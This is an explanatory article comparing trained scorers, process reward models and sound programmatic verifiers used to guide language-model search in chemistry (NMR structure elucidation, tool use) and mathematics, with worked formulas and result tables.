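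The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter, and K-MSE sets it to 0.07. Suppose the matched pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the only mismatched pair has a similarity of 0.7. The matched pair's term is about 4.2 times as large as the mismatched pair's (exp(0.1/0.07)), so the fraction is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the mismatched pair were also at 0.8, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were at 0.5, the loss would be 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the mismatched pairs whose similarity is closest to the matched pair's.

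How much chemistry the scorer learns depends on how hard those pairs are. A random batch of molecules from ZINC will seldom contain two isomers. Many mismatched pairs will differ in their number of carbons, or only one molecule will have an aromatic ring. A network can separate these without learning where a CH2 beside an oxygen absorbs.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs. Two crops from the same picture usually share their colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little about what the picture showed. They removed this shortcut by changing the colours at random. The equivalent for K-MSE would be to include isomers among the mismatched pairs, but Zhuang and colleagues don't report doing so. Fang and Wang (2026) reused the scorer in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* and pointed out that it can give high rewards to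 wrong isomers with similar NMR signals.

### One cycle of the search

Before the search begins, K-MSE's scorer compares the spectrum with every fragment in its knowledge base and retrieves the one or two that fit best. The fragments come from more than four million molecules in a public database, and the researchers kept only those that appeared at least 1,000 times.

This task differs slightly from the one the scorer was trained on, because a fragment accounts for only part of a spectrum. The scorer still retrieved relevant fragments more often than a method based on the language model's own description of the molecule. The language model receives descriptions of the retrieved fragments, with a warning that the molecule may contain none of them, and writes a first answer.

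Suppose the first answer to the methyl propanoate puzzle is ethyl acetate, and the scorer gives it 0.40. The search now has only this answer to work on. A program draws its structure and computes its formula, and the language model receives both with the original puzzle. Zhuang and colleagues added the drawing and the formula because language models often misread a structure from SMILES alone.

The instructions tell the model to act as a strict critic and to treat the NMR data as reliable. It must check three things:

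1. whether the answer interpreted the NMR signals correctly
2. whether the formula of the proposed molecule matches the required one
3. whether each part of the structure agrees with the NMR data

The critic must not propose a correction. Here the formula matches, so a good critique would point to the CH2 signal at 2.32 ppm. The language model then uses the critique to rewrite the answer in a separate step.

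K-MSE therefore still depends on self-critique, but only to suggest changes. The trained scorer evaluates whether they helped. This division matters because the rewriting instructions require the new answer to differ from the old one, so if the old answer was right, the new one must be wrong. A system that always kept its latest answer would then lose the right molecule, but K-MSE keeps every answer in the tree and can return to an earlier one.

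Suppose the rewritten answer is methyl propanoate and the scorer gives it 0.60. That number becomes the new answer's value. The program then updates the value *Q* of the answer that led to it:

new Q = 0.5 × (value of the new answer) + 0.5 × (old Q)

The value of ethyl acetate rises from 0.40 to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. The most recent result always has a weight of one half. If the next revision of ethyl acetate scored only 0.20, its value would drop to 0.35, even though it had already led to a good answer.

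Once the tree has several answers, the program has to choose which to revise. Starting from the first answer, it compares the alternatives by

priority = Q + c √[ (ln P + 1) / (N + ε) ],

where *N* is the number of times the search has visited the answer and *P* is the number of times it has visited the answer's parent. K-MSE sets *c* to 1 and ε to 0.1. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as an answer gets more visits, and ε prevents division by zero.

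Suppose the search has visited the parent three times. Child A has a value of 0.5 and two visits, while child B has a value of 0.3 and one visit.

| | Value | Visits | Bonus | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child A | 0.5 | 2 | √(2.10 / 2.1) = 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Child B | 0.3 | 1 | √(2.10 / 1.1) = 1.38 | 1.68 |

The program chooses B, despite its lower value. For A to be chosen, its value would have to exceed B's by more than 0.38. Fang and Wang argue that this is a general weakness of such rules in short searches, where the bonus for seldom-tried answers outweighs differences in quality. They found that K-MSE's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.18 of their full range, so a difference of 0.38 would be unusual.

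Each answer can have at most two revisions, and the search normally lasts eight cycles. The program then returns the molecule that received the highest reward from the scorer when it first appeared, regardless of the running values. In such a small tree, the scorer probably influences the result more through this final choice than by guiding the search.

The two revisions of an answer may also be much alike, although they are separate nodes in the tree. Zhuang and colleagues set the language model's randomness to zero to make their results easier to reproduce. With that setting, a model asked to criticise the same answer twice is likely to write much the same critique and revision both times.

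### Results on MolPuzzle

Zhuang and colleagues tested K-MSE with four base models: Llama 3.2 11B (a small open model) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o1. They compared it with a single attempt at step-by-step reasoning on every model. On all but o1, they also compared it with self-refinement, majority voting, MCT Self-Refine and debate. The first three of these had the same budget as K-MSE, eight rounds or attempts. In debate, copies of the model argue for up to four rounds, and a judge, also a language model, decides the answer.

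| Exact match | Llama 3.2 11B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 1.4% | 3.7% | 27.8% | 74.1% |
| Self-refinement | 2.3% | 6.9% | 25.0% | – |
| Majority voting | 1.9% | 8.3% | 34.7% | – |
| Debate | 0.9% | 7.9% | 31.0% | – |
| MCT Self-Refine | 0.4% | 6.9% | 28.2% | – |
| K-MSE | 11.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 78.7% |

K-MSE raised the number of correct molecules out of 216 from 60 to 125 with GPT-4o, and from 8 to 59 with GPT-4o mini. It far outperformed every other method on every model.

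The results for MCT Self-Refine are the most informative, because it searches much as K-MSE does but relies on the language model's own scores. Although it had produced large gains in mathematics, it helped GPT-4o identify just one more molecule on these puzzles than a single attempt did. With self-refinement, GPT-4o identified six fewer than with a single attempt. Majority voting, which doesn't judge individual answers, did better than either method.

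Zhuang and colleagues say that methods based on self-correction can amplify a weak model's errors, and cite Llama's lower scores with debate and MCT Self-Refine. But Llama got three molecules right in a single attempt, two with debate and one with MCT Self-Refine, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o got six fewer molecules right when it refined its own answers, which is somewhat better evidence.

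K-MSE helped Llama less than it helped GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The researchers think this is because a model with little skill in chemistry can't make full use of the system. This is plausible, since a scorer can't select the right molecule if the language model never proposes it.

They attribute o1's small gain, from 160 molecules to 170, to the model already being close to the maximum. But they gave o1 only two cycles of search, while the other models had eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved 79.8% of the puzzles in a single attempt, more than o1 had, and 89.8% when Fang and Wang ran it with K-MSE for 16 cycles. So a model that starts high can still gain more than o1 did, and the shorter search may partly explain o1's small gain.

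The table comparing K-MSE with other methods shows that the whole system works, but not how much of the gain comes from the scorer. Besides better scores, K-MSE gave the language model retrieved fragments, a drawing of its answer and the answer's formula.

K-MSE also had an obvious weakness, which was that many of its final answers had the wrong molecular formula. With GPT-4o, 71.1% of final answers had the required formula, up from 48.6% in a single attempt, but about 62 of the 216 still had the wrong number of some atom. The puzzle states the formula and the critic receives it, but the scorer that chooses the final answer isn't given it. A program that counted atoms could have rejected every answer with the wrong formula.

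Zhuang and colleagues counted the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, that GPT-4o mini used on each puzzle. K-MSE used fewer than either self-refinement or MCT Self-Refine. It probably used fewer than MCT Self-Refine partly because its language model doesn't do the scoring. The count leaves out the computation for training and running the scorer, but such a small network needs little by comparison.

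### The same search with two different judges

In a more direct test, Zhuang and colleagues ran K-MSE on GPT-4o mini with either the trained scorer or a language model as the scorer. The trained scorer roughly doubled the rate of exact matches, from 13.4% to 27.3%. The system's other parts must also help, because even with the language model as scorer, GPT-4o mini did better than it did with any of the methods outside K-MSE.

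The researchers then checked how well each judge's rewards followed the true quality of the answers, which they measured by fingerprint similarity to the right molecule. A correlation of 1 would mean the rewards rose exactly in line with the similarity, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The trained scorer's correlation was 0.53 and the language model's was 0.03. The language model gave most answers a reward above 0.7.

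Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the model gives high marks because it is biased towards approving its own answers, but they didn't test this, for example by having it score another model's answers. The main problem is that good and bad answers received much the same marks. High marks alone would do little harm, because a judge that added 0.3 to every accurate score would still rank the answers correctly, and the search would still choose the best one.

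A simple calculation shows what the two correlations mean for a search. Suppose that a system has eight candidates, that their rewards and true qualities follow a normal distribution, and that the system picks the candidate with the highest reward. On average, the highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between reward and quality is *r*, the true quality of the chosen candidate is on average

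r × 1.42

standard deviations above the mean. The same assumptions give the chance that a judge will prefer the better of two random candidates, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Judge | Correlation with true quality | Prefers the better of two | Average gain from best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 100% | 1.42 standard deviations |
| Trained scorer | 0.53 | 68% | 0.75 standard deviations |
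| Language model | 0.03 | 51% | 0.04 standard deviations |

If the candidates' similarity to the true molecule had a standard deviation of 0.2, the trained scorer would improve the average similarity by about 0.15 and the language model by less than 0.01. With 16 candidates, the highest draw averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the language model's gain would rise only from 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations, while the trained scorer's would rise from 0.75 to 0.94.

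These numbers are only a rough guide to how scoring works in K-MSE. The answers in its tree aren't independent, because most are revisions of one another. The correlations also seem to pool answers to many puzzles, whereas the search has to rank answers to the same puzzle. A scorer could achieve a high pooled correlation by giving high marks to answers to easy puzzles, where most are good, and low marks to answers to hard ones. That wouldn't help the search choose between two answers to the same puzzle, such as ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate.

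Fingerprint similarity may also favour the trained scorer slightly, since the scorer uses the same fingerprints to represent each molecule. Two molecules with similar fingerprints tend to get similar embeddings, and therefore similar rewards. Exact match doesn't have this problem, and the trained scorer also does better on that measure.

However, this test compared the trained scorer with a weak language model, GPT-4o mini. That model did no better than chance when Bran and colleagues asked it to judge synthesis routes, a task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better. The correlation of 0.03 is strong evidence that a small general model can't judge its own answers to these puzzles. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the same measurement for GPT-4o or o1, which solved far more of the puzzles and may have been better judges.

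## Other trained scorers used in search, in mathematics and chemistry

K-MSE's scorer assesses only complete molecules, but many scorers in mathematics grade each step of a solution. Training a step-by-step scorer requires examples of good and bad steps in a proof or calculation. These are harder to get than the examples Zhuang and colleagues used, which paired molecules with right and wrong spectra.

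### From graded answers to graded steps

The first scorers were trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, called a verifier, on solutions to grade-school math word problems. They then used it to score many new solutions to each problem and selected the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N.

Training an outcome reward model of this kind means reducing

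L = −[ A log r + (1 − A) log(1 − r) ],

where *A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the model's score between 0 and 1. If a right answer gets a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gets 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

A solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and training on the label then reinforces the faults too. A wrong answer doesn't show which step caused it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label individual steps instead. Their dataset, PRM800K, made it possible to train process reward models by summing the same loss over every step, but it required hundreds of thousands of human judgements.

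Later that year, Math-Shepherd replaced the human labels with automatic ones. A language model finishes a partial solution several times, and the latest step's value is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. Suppose a model working on the methyl propanoate puzzle has just written that the signal at 3.65 ppm is a CH3 attached to oxygen. If 3 of 8 completions from that point end in methyl propanoate, the step's value is 3/8 = 0.375. A cruder version gives the step a value of 1 if any completion succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Both versions still need the right answer to every training problem, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

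These labels measure how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A correct step may get 0 if it leads towards a method the model can't carry out, and a false step may get a fairly high value if the model later ignores it.

The labels are also noisy. With 8 completions and a true success rate of 0.375, the standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or about 0.17, so another eight completions could easily give 0.25 or 0.5. Using 64 completions would reduce the error to 0.06 but require eight times as much sampling. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found that a scorer trained this way could give very different scores to solutions that were all correct, especially on hard problems. They attribute much of this to the small number of completions.

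### Step values in ReST-MCTS\*

A success rate takes no account of how much of the problem remains. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, use a value that also measures progress. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 only when the solution arrives at the correct answer. After step *k*, the value is

v(k) = max[ v(k−1) + w(k), 0 ],

and the step's contribution is

w(k) = [ (1 − v(k−1)) / (m + 1) ] × (1 − 2r).

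Here *m* is the number of steps still needed after this one. Confusingly, *r* is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one, so the last bracket is +1 or −1.

In a solution that needs four steps, the first correct step leaves three to go, so it adds (1 − 0)/(3 + 1) = 0.25 to the value. Each later correct step also adds 0.25, taking the value to 0.50, 0.75 and then 1. If the third step is wrong, the solution still needs two correct steps, so the value changes by −(1 − 0.50)/(2 + 1) = −0.17, from 0.50 to 0.33.

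Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to predict this value from the question and the steps so far. For science questions, they started with 11,554 worked solutions and assumed every step was correct. To get bad steps, they asked a weak model to continue the solutions and treated everything it wrote as wrong. Some of those steps were probably right, but the method took little effort and produced about 473,000 examples. For mathematics, they needed only the final answers. They built a tree of attempts for each problem and counted a step as correct if some branch from it reached the right answer.

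The search, called MCTS\*, chooses where to continue much as K-MSE's search does, but each node is an unfinished solution. If the chosen solution has a value of at least 0.9, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the language model writes several possible next steps, and the scorer gives each one a value.

The program then looks ahead from the most promising step. The language model continues for a few more steps, keeping only the best-scoring continuation each time, and the program takes a weighted average of the highest value found and the original value. With equal weights, a step valued at 0.5 whose continuation reached 0.8 would get a new value of 0.65. In backpropagation, an earlier node's value becomes the average of its children's values, weighted by visits. If that step had two visits and its only sibling had one visit and a value of 0.35, their parent's value would be (2 ×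 0.65 + 0.35)/3 = 0.55.

Before each expansion, the language model also criticises the solution so far. It can suggest what to try next or indicate that the reasoning is finished, but it doesn't set the values. K-MSE divides the work in much the same way.

The scorer helped only modestly at first. When it chose among 256 solutions to each grade-school word problem, 87.5% of its choices were right, compared with 87.1% for Math-Shepherd's scorer and 86.2% for an outcome reward model. On 500 problems from MATH, the figures were 39.0%, 37.3% and 36.4%. These gaps may overstate the new scorer's advantage, because Zhang and colleagues combined it with majority voting and used the other two alone. Further rounds of training on solutions found by the search itself made a clearer difference. The search then reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for majority voting with the same number of tokens.

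On college-level science problems, the search raised the accuracy of GLM4, a general language model, from 12.7% to 16.8%. Its score on one set of chemistry problems rose from 23.1% to 28.2%. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, gained less than one percentage point overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its poor step-by-step reasoning, much as Zhuang and colleagues explain Llama's small gain from K-MSE.

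### Replacing the answer key with self-evaluation

If a model could judge its own steps, completions and an answer key would be unnecessary. While developing a scorer called Tree-PLV, He, Shen and colleagues tested whether a model can do this (*Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, 2024).

Tree-PLV learns from pairs of alternative next steps. For each alternative, the researchers calculated the share of completions that reached the right answer, and they kept a pair only if the shares differed by at least 0.375. A step that succeeded in 6 of 8 completions could therefore form a pair with one that succeeded in 2 of 8, but not with one that succeeded in 4. Training widens the gap between the scores of the better and worse solutions from the point where they diverge:

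L = −Σ log σ( score of better − score of worse ),

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Comparing pairs suits best-of-N, which only needs the scorer to rank solutions. It also reduces the harm from noisy values, because an error matters only if it puts the two steps in the wrong order.

He and colleagues then trained a second verifier under the same settings, but with preferences based on the language model's own evaluations of the steps. On the grade-school problems, it did significantly worse than Tree-PLV with every model they tried as the source of solutions. The two versions also used different searches to build their trees, so the difference in preferences may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that training a separate scorer helps little if it learns only from the proposing model's evaluations. Tree-PLV's training also used completions from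 a language model, but the answer key determined which of them counted as successes.

The main experiments had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 solutions to each problem, and compared four ways of choosing among them:

| Correct answers | Mistral, word problems | Mistral, MATH | WizardMath, word problems | WizardMath, MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 67.6% | 17.0% | 88.9% | 38.8% |
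| Outcome reward model | 70.7% | 14.4% | 84.3% | 24.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 74.9% | 21.2% | 89.2% | 39.8% |
| Tree-PLV | 82.8% | 26.8% | 90.1% | 40.2% |

On the word problems, Tree-PLV beat majority voting by 15 percentage points with Mistral, a general model, but by only about one point with WizardMath, which has had extra training in mathematics. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting in three of the four comparisons, so training a scorer does not guarantee better results than counting answers.

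### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Most of these scorers read a step and output a number directly. In 2025, several groups instead trained verifiers to write out their reasoning first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) summarises this design as thinking and then judging. *R-PRM* (2025), for example, describes a model that analyses each step's purpose, sources and calculations before answering yes or no.

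*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its verifier, ThinkPRM. The problem asks for the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block after a unit cube is cut from one corner. In the solution being checked, the area stays at 40. The verifier recalculates the original area, works out that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts the step. A scorer that doesn't write out its reasoning has to judge the step in one pass, however complicated the geometry.

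Khalifa and colleagues first tried ordinary reasoning models as judges, without extra training. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the results by three or four points. Some models solved the problem again instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Some failures therefore had little to do with mathematical knowledge.

The remedy was a small amount of training. The researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks, all of reasonable length and with verdicts that matched the human labels on every step. Those checks covered about 8,000 labelled steps, roughly 1% of the dataset. ThinkPRM, trained on these checks, outperformed conventional scorers trained on the whole dataset, by up to 8 points on a test of finding the first error in a solution. It also outperformed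 them on physics questions and programming, although its training examples were all mathematical.

This result narrows the gap between self-judgement and trained scorers. Most of ThinkPRM's ability to check mathematics must have come from the general model it started as, because 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. The human labels mainly trained it to use that ability reliably. A chemical scorer could work the same way only if its starting model had already learned enough about spectra.

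Other designs use even less outside information. *PRISM* (2026) simply instructs a language model to write a note of up to 12 words on each step and mark the step +1, 0 or −1. Any step that depends on an earlier mistake automatically gets −1. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training without an answer key, using labels that a model produces by checking each solution up to 16 times and combining the verdicts. As with majority voting, this repetition can remove random errors but not errors the model makes consistently.

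### When step scores help a search

A process reward model ought to be most useful in a tree search, where it can direct effort away from bad steps. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no such advantage. They tested one language model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
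| --- | --- |
| Majority vote of 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 8, by the score of the final step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

Tree search used many more tokens than best-of-8 and was no more accurate. The last row shows that the language model often produced a right answer that the scorer failed to choose. A perfect scorer would have gained 8.4 points over majority voting, and this one gained 1.3.

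Part of the explanation is that the scores were less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with whether the answer would be right was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps before that. Best-of-N can rely on the later scores, but a greedy search has to choose steps using the earlier ones. Monte Carlo tree search did relatively well in this study because it used only the scores of finished solutions. The scores were also less accurate on kinds of problems that the scorer hadn't been trained on.

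Wang and colleagues had somewhat better results with other models. On grade-school problems, best-of-N reached 81.9% and Monte Carlo tree search reached 83.8%, but the tree search used about 13 times as many tokens. It wasted many of them on equivalent steps, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". Erratic scores also made the search switch between branches without finishing them.

They merged equivalent steps and averaged the scores of several verifiers. They also changed the training so that a step's target value depended partly on the predicted values of later steps, which is less noisy than relying on a few completions. Together these changes raised accuracy to 85.3% and cut the number of tokens by about three quarters.

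Newer scorers may guide search better. *GPRM* (2026) describes a scorer that judges each step using the steps that follow it. When it chose the best of eight finished solutions, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 50.1%, barely above the 49.6% with *R-PRM*'s scorer. When it guided the choice of each step, accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 49.4% with *R-PRM*'s scorer. Without the later steps, the new scorer's accuracy in guided search was only 48.6%.

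That improvement required 72% more tokens, presumably because the system has to generate the later steps, which don't exist yet during a search. The results fit those of Cinquin and colleagues, whose scorer had to judge unfinished solutions without seeing the steps that followed. K-MSE avoids this problem by scoring complete molecules, but it has to finish every attempt.

### CheMatAgent: scoring calls to chemical tools

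A model that can propose a whole molecule at once doesn't need step scores for structure puzzles. Other chemical tasks involve a long series of actions, and a single score at the end gives little guidance about each action. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) makes this argument for models that use software tools. *HaPRL* (2026) provides some evidence from training a model to search within images. Rewarding the quality of the search as well as the answer raised one model's average score from 34.0 to 44.3.

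*LLMs for Chemistry and Materials Science through Tree-Search Based Tool Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies step scores to chemistry. Its system, CheMatAgent, can call 137 tools, 82 of them from a software package for analysing materials. For example, to find the molecular weight of a compound identified only by name, the system would first call a tool that converts the name to SMILES, then pass the result to another that calculates the weight.

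One language model chooses the tool and a second fills in its inputs. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The first model proposes several possible calls, and the program discards duplicates.
2. The process reward model gives each new call a starting value.
3. The program selects a promising branch.
4. The models continue from there until they have an answer.
5. The outcome reward model scores the answer, and the program uses that score to update every call that led to it.

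If the answer is wrong, the first model also writes an analysis of what happened, which it can use in later rounds.

In the training data for the process reward model, a call is labeled 1 if it matches the standard sequence for that question and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome reward model learns from a weighted average of two grades, one from a GPT model that grades the answer and one from rules that compare the calls with the standard sequence. With equal weights, a grade of 0.9 from GPT and 0.5 from the rules would give a target of 0.7.

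The update formula gives the outcome score most of the influence. After each visit, the value *V* of a call changes by

V ← V + (R − V)/N,

where *R* is the outcome score and *N* is the number of visits, including this one. Suppose the process reward model gives a call 0.6 and the first answer from it scores 0.9. If the count starts at zero, *N* is now 1 and the value becomes 0.6 + (0.9 − 0.6)/1 = 0.9. The starting value has disappeared. So the process reward model helps decide which branches to try first, and the outcome reward model takes over once the search has tried them.

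Wu and colleagues say that their trained scorers surpass GPT-4o. In the relevant comparison, they ran the search with Llama 3.1 8B and changed only the scorers. The share of final answers that passed was 72.3% when GPT-4o graded the answers and the tool-choosing model scored the steps, and 72.2% with the two trained scorers. The trained scorers slightly improved the choice of tools, but the tools returned the right results slightly less often. These figures support the weaker claim that small trained scorers can replace GPT-4o in this search without much loss. GPT-4o also decided which final answers passed, which complicates even this comparison a little.

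### MACROS: predicting the spectrum of each candidate

A chemist who suspects that an unknown is ethyl acetate can predict the spectrum ethyl acetate should give and compare it with the measured one. A forward simulator automates the prediction. Predicting a spectrum from a molecule is usually easier than identifying a molecule from its spectrum, because a known molecule has a definite spectrum, whereas several molecules may seem to fit the same data.

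*Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes MACROS, a system built around such a simulator. One trained model drafts molecules from the spectra. A second, Mol2Spec, predicts the infrared and NMR spectra of each draft from its SMILES. The program ranks the drafts, and a third model uses the best ones as starting points for new candidates. All three are specialised models, trained on more than 100 million simulated spectra and then on measured ones. Mol2Spec works in a single pass, while conventional simulation has to calculate the molecule's three-dimensional shape and can take minutes.

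On 1,000 test molecules, Mol2Spec's predictions were wrong by an average of 0.16 ppm for proton NMR and 1.34 ppm for carbon NMR. The CH2 proton signals of methyl propanoate and ethyl acetate are 1.80 ppm apart, so predictions with the average proton error would distinguish the two molecules.

The refined answers were closer to the true molecules than the first drafts. On NMRGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules from NMR data, average fingerprint similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.64. On three other datasets it rose from 0.47 to 0.56, from 0.55 to 0.71 and from 0.57 to 0.67. These gains come from revising the molecules as well as choosing among them, so they don't measure the scoring alone.

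A more direct measure is the concordance index, the chance that a score puts two candidates in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and MACROS's combined score reached 0.71. That is close to the 0.68 implied by the correlation for K-MSE's scorer, although the two systems judged different molecules. MACROS's combined score also placed the true structure in the top tenth of candidates in 31% of cases.

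The combined score uses the similarity between the predicted and measured infrared spectra and the drafting model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the characters of the SMILES string. Neither part comes from NMR. That confidence is a form of self-assessment, and it had a correlation of more than 0.4 with the true similarity. A specialised model's probabilities can evidently be informative, even though GPT-4o mini's written marks for its own molecules were almost worthless.

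Xue and colleagues left NMR similarity out of that score because it was high for almost all candidates, whereas infrared similarity was higher for candidates closer to the true molecule. They suggest that the drafting model relies mainly on the NMR data, so even its wrong molecules tend to fit that data. The infrared spectrum can then reveal errors because the drafts depend on it less.

The method of comparison may also have contributed. The program pairs the predicted NMR signals with the measured ones so that the total difference in shift is as small as possible. Suppose the unknown is methyl propanoate, the candidate is ethyl acetate and the simulator is perfect:

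| Measured signal | Signal paired with it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.11 ppm, triplet | 1.25 ppm, triplet | 0.14 ppm |
| 2.32 ppm, quartet | 2.05 ppm, singlet | 0.27 ppm |
| 3.65 ppm, singlet | 4.12 ppm, quartet | 0.47 ppm |

The average difference is only 0.29 ppm, not far above Mol2Spec's normal error, because the program has paired a CH2 with a CH3 twice. If it had to match triplets with triplets and quartets with quartets, the average would be 1.18 ppm and the wrong isomer would stand out. Carbon signals might still separate these two molecules, so this can be only part of the explanation. Still, an accurate simulator can produce a weak score if the comparison ignores useful evidence such as splitting patterns.

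On 380 natural products with only proton and carbon NMR data, MACROS's refinement still raised the average similarity from 0.56 to 0.63, so infrared similarity can't account for all of its improvement either. The gain on these compounds must have come from the revisions, the model's confidence or whatever information remained in the NMR comparison.

### What the scorer knows that the proposer does not

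These scorers get their advantage over the proposing model from different places:

| Scorer | What it judges | Source of its extra knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReST-MCTS\*, Tree-PLV | Steps in a solution | Right answers to the training problems |
| ThinkPRM | Steps in a solution | Human labels, used to select good examples of checking |
| CheMatAgent | Tool calls and final answers | Reference sequences of calls, plus GPT's grades |
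| K-MSE | Complete molecules | 9,000 molecules with simulated NMR spectra |
| MACROS | Complete molecules | Practice at predicting spectra, and an infrared spectrum that the drafts use little |

In mathematics, the extra knowledge is available only during training. On a new problem, the scorer receives the same question and steps as the proposing model, without an answer key. It can help because it has learned which kinds of steps tend to lead to right answers, but Cinquin and colleagues found that its advantage shrinks on unfamiliar problems.

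A chemical scorer can compare every new candidate with the measured spectrum. The model proposing the candidates usually has that spectrum too, so the scorer's value depends on whether it can interpret the spectrum better than that model. K-MSE's scorer is probably much better at this than general language models, because they have had little practice at matching molecules to NMR signals. MACROS's drafting model, however, has learned from far more NMR data than K-MSE's scorer has, so adding that scorer to MACROS would probably help little, even though it helped GPT-4o mini a great deal.

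## The case for exact checks and programmed rewards

K-MSE's scorer and others like it learned to judge from examples, so any of them can be wrong about a particular answer. A program that counts atoms doesn't have this problem, and it would have caught every wrong formula among K-MSE's final answers. Because of cases like this, some researchers would use programs instead of learned judges wherever a program can decide whether an answer is right.

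### Verifiers that never accept a wrong answer

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Sound verifiers are easy to build for some tasks. For example, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) checked answers to the Game of 24 with a program that evaluated each expression and compared the result with 24.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose pairing language models with sound verifiers in a loop:

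1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Programs called hard critics test it against the rules of the task. In a classical planning problem, one such program follows the actions in order, tests whether each is possible, and tests whether the last one reaches the goal.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

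A language model can still comment on matters such as style, but it does not judge whether the plan is correct. People also take no part in the planning loop. An expert approves the rules once for each kind of task, and the user clarifies the problem at the start.

Kambhampati and colleagues, writing about the models of early 2024, argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. The case for sound verifiers doesn't need such a strong claim. Even if a model is right 99 times in 100, there may be no sign of which answer is wrong, and a sound verifier would reject that answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends pairing o1, a stronger planner, with a sound verifier, partly for this guarantee.

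A sound verifier does not guarantee that the system will often find an answer, because the language model must first propose a correct plan. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from a sound verifier raised success to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, though any plan the system returned was still correct.

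Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds for each problem:

| Correct answers | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
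| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics helped everywhere, but many problems remained unsolved. On the hardest trips, which had ten cities, GPT-4o solved none of the 200 problems without the critics and six with them.

The critics came from the benchmarks' own grading code, so the language model could in effect retry until its answer passed. This is fair when the rules follow from the question, as in calendar scheduling, but someone has to write the code for each new task. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could, with small corrections, write critics about as good as the existing ones.

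The guarantee also covers only what the critics test. The third task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic tests only whether each meeting can take place, so a workable plan that meets too few friends would pass.

### Chemical checks that can only rule molecules out

Most chemical checks can rule out wrong answers but can't confirm right ones. A program can safely reject a molecule with the wrong formula, for example, but a matching formula doesn't prove the molecule is right, because all its isomers share that formula. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar limit in space mission planning, where each specialist can at best certify that they have no objection to a plan.

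A check like this can still be very useful. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a model's answers are right, and that a check accepts every right answer along with a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / [ p + (1 − p) f ].

For a sound check, *f* is 0 and the share is 1. When GPT-4o attempted each MolPuzzle molecule once, 27.8% of its answers were right and 48.6% had the required formula. So *p* is 0.278, *f* is (0.486 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278) = 0.29, and the share is 57%. Rejecting every answer with the wrong formula would double the accuracy of the remaining answers, but three wrong answers would still pass for every four right ones.

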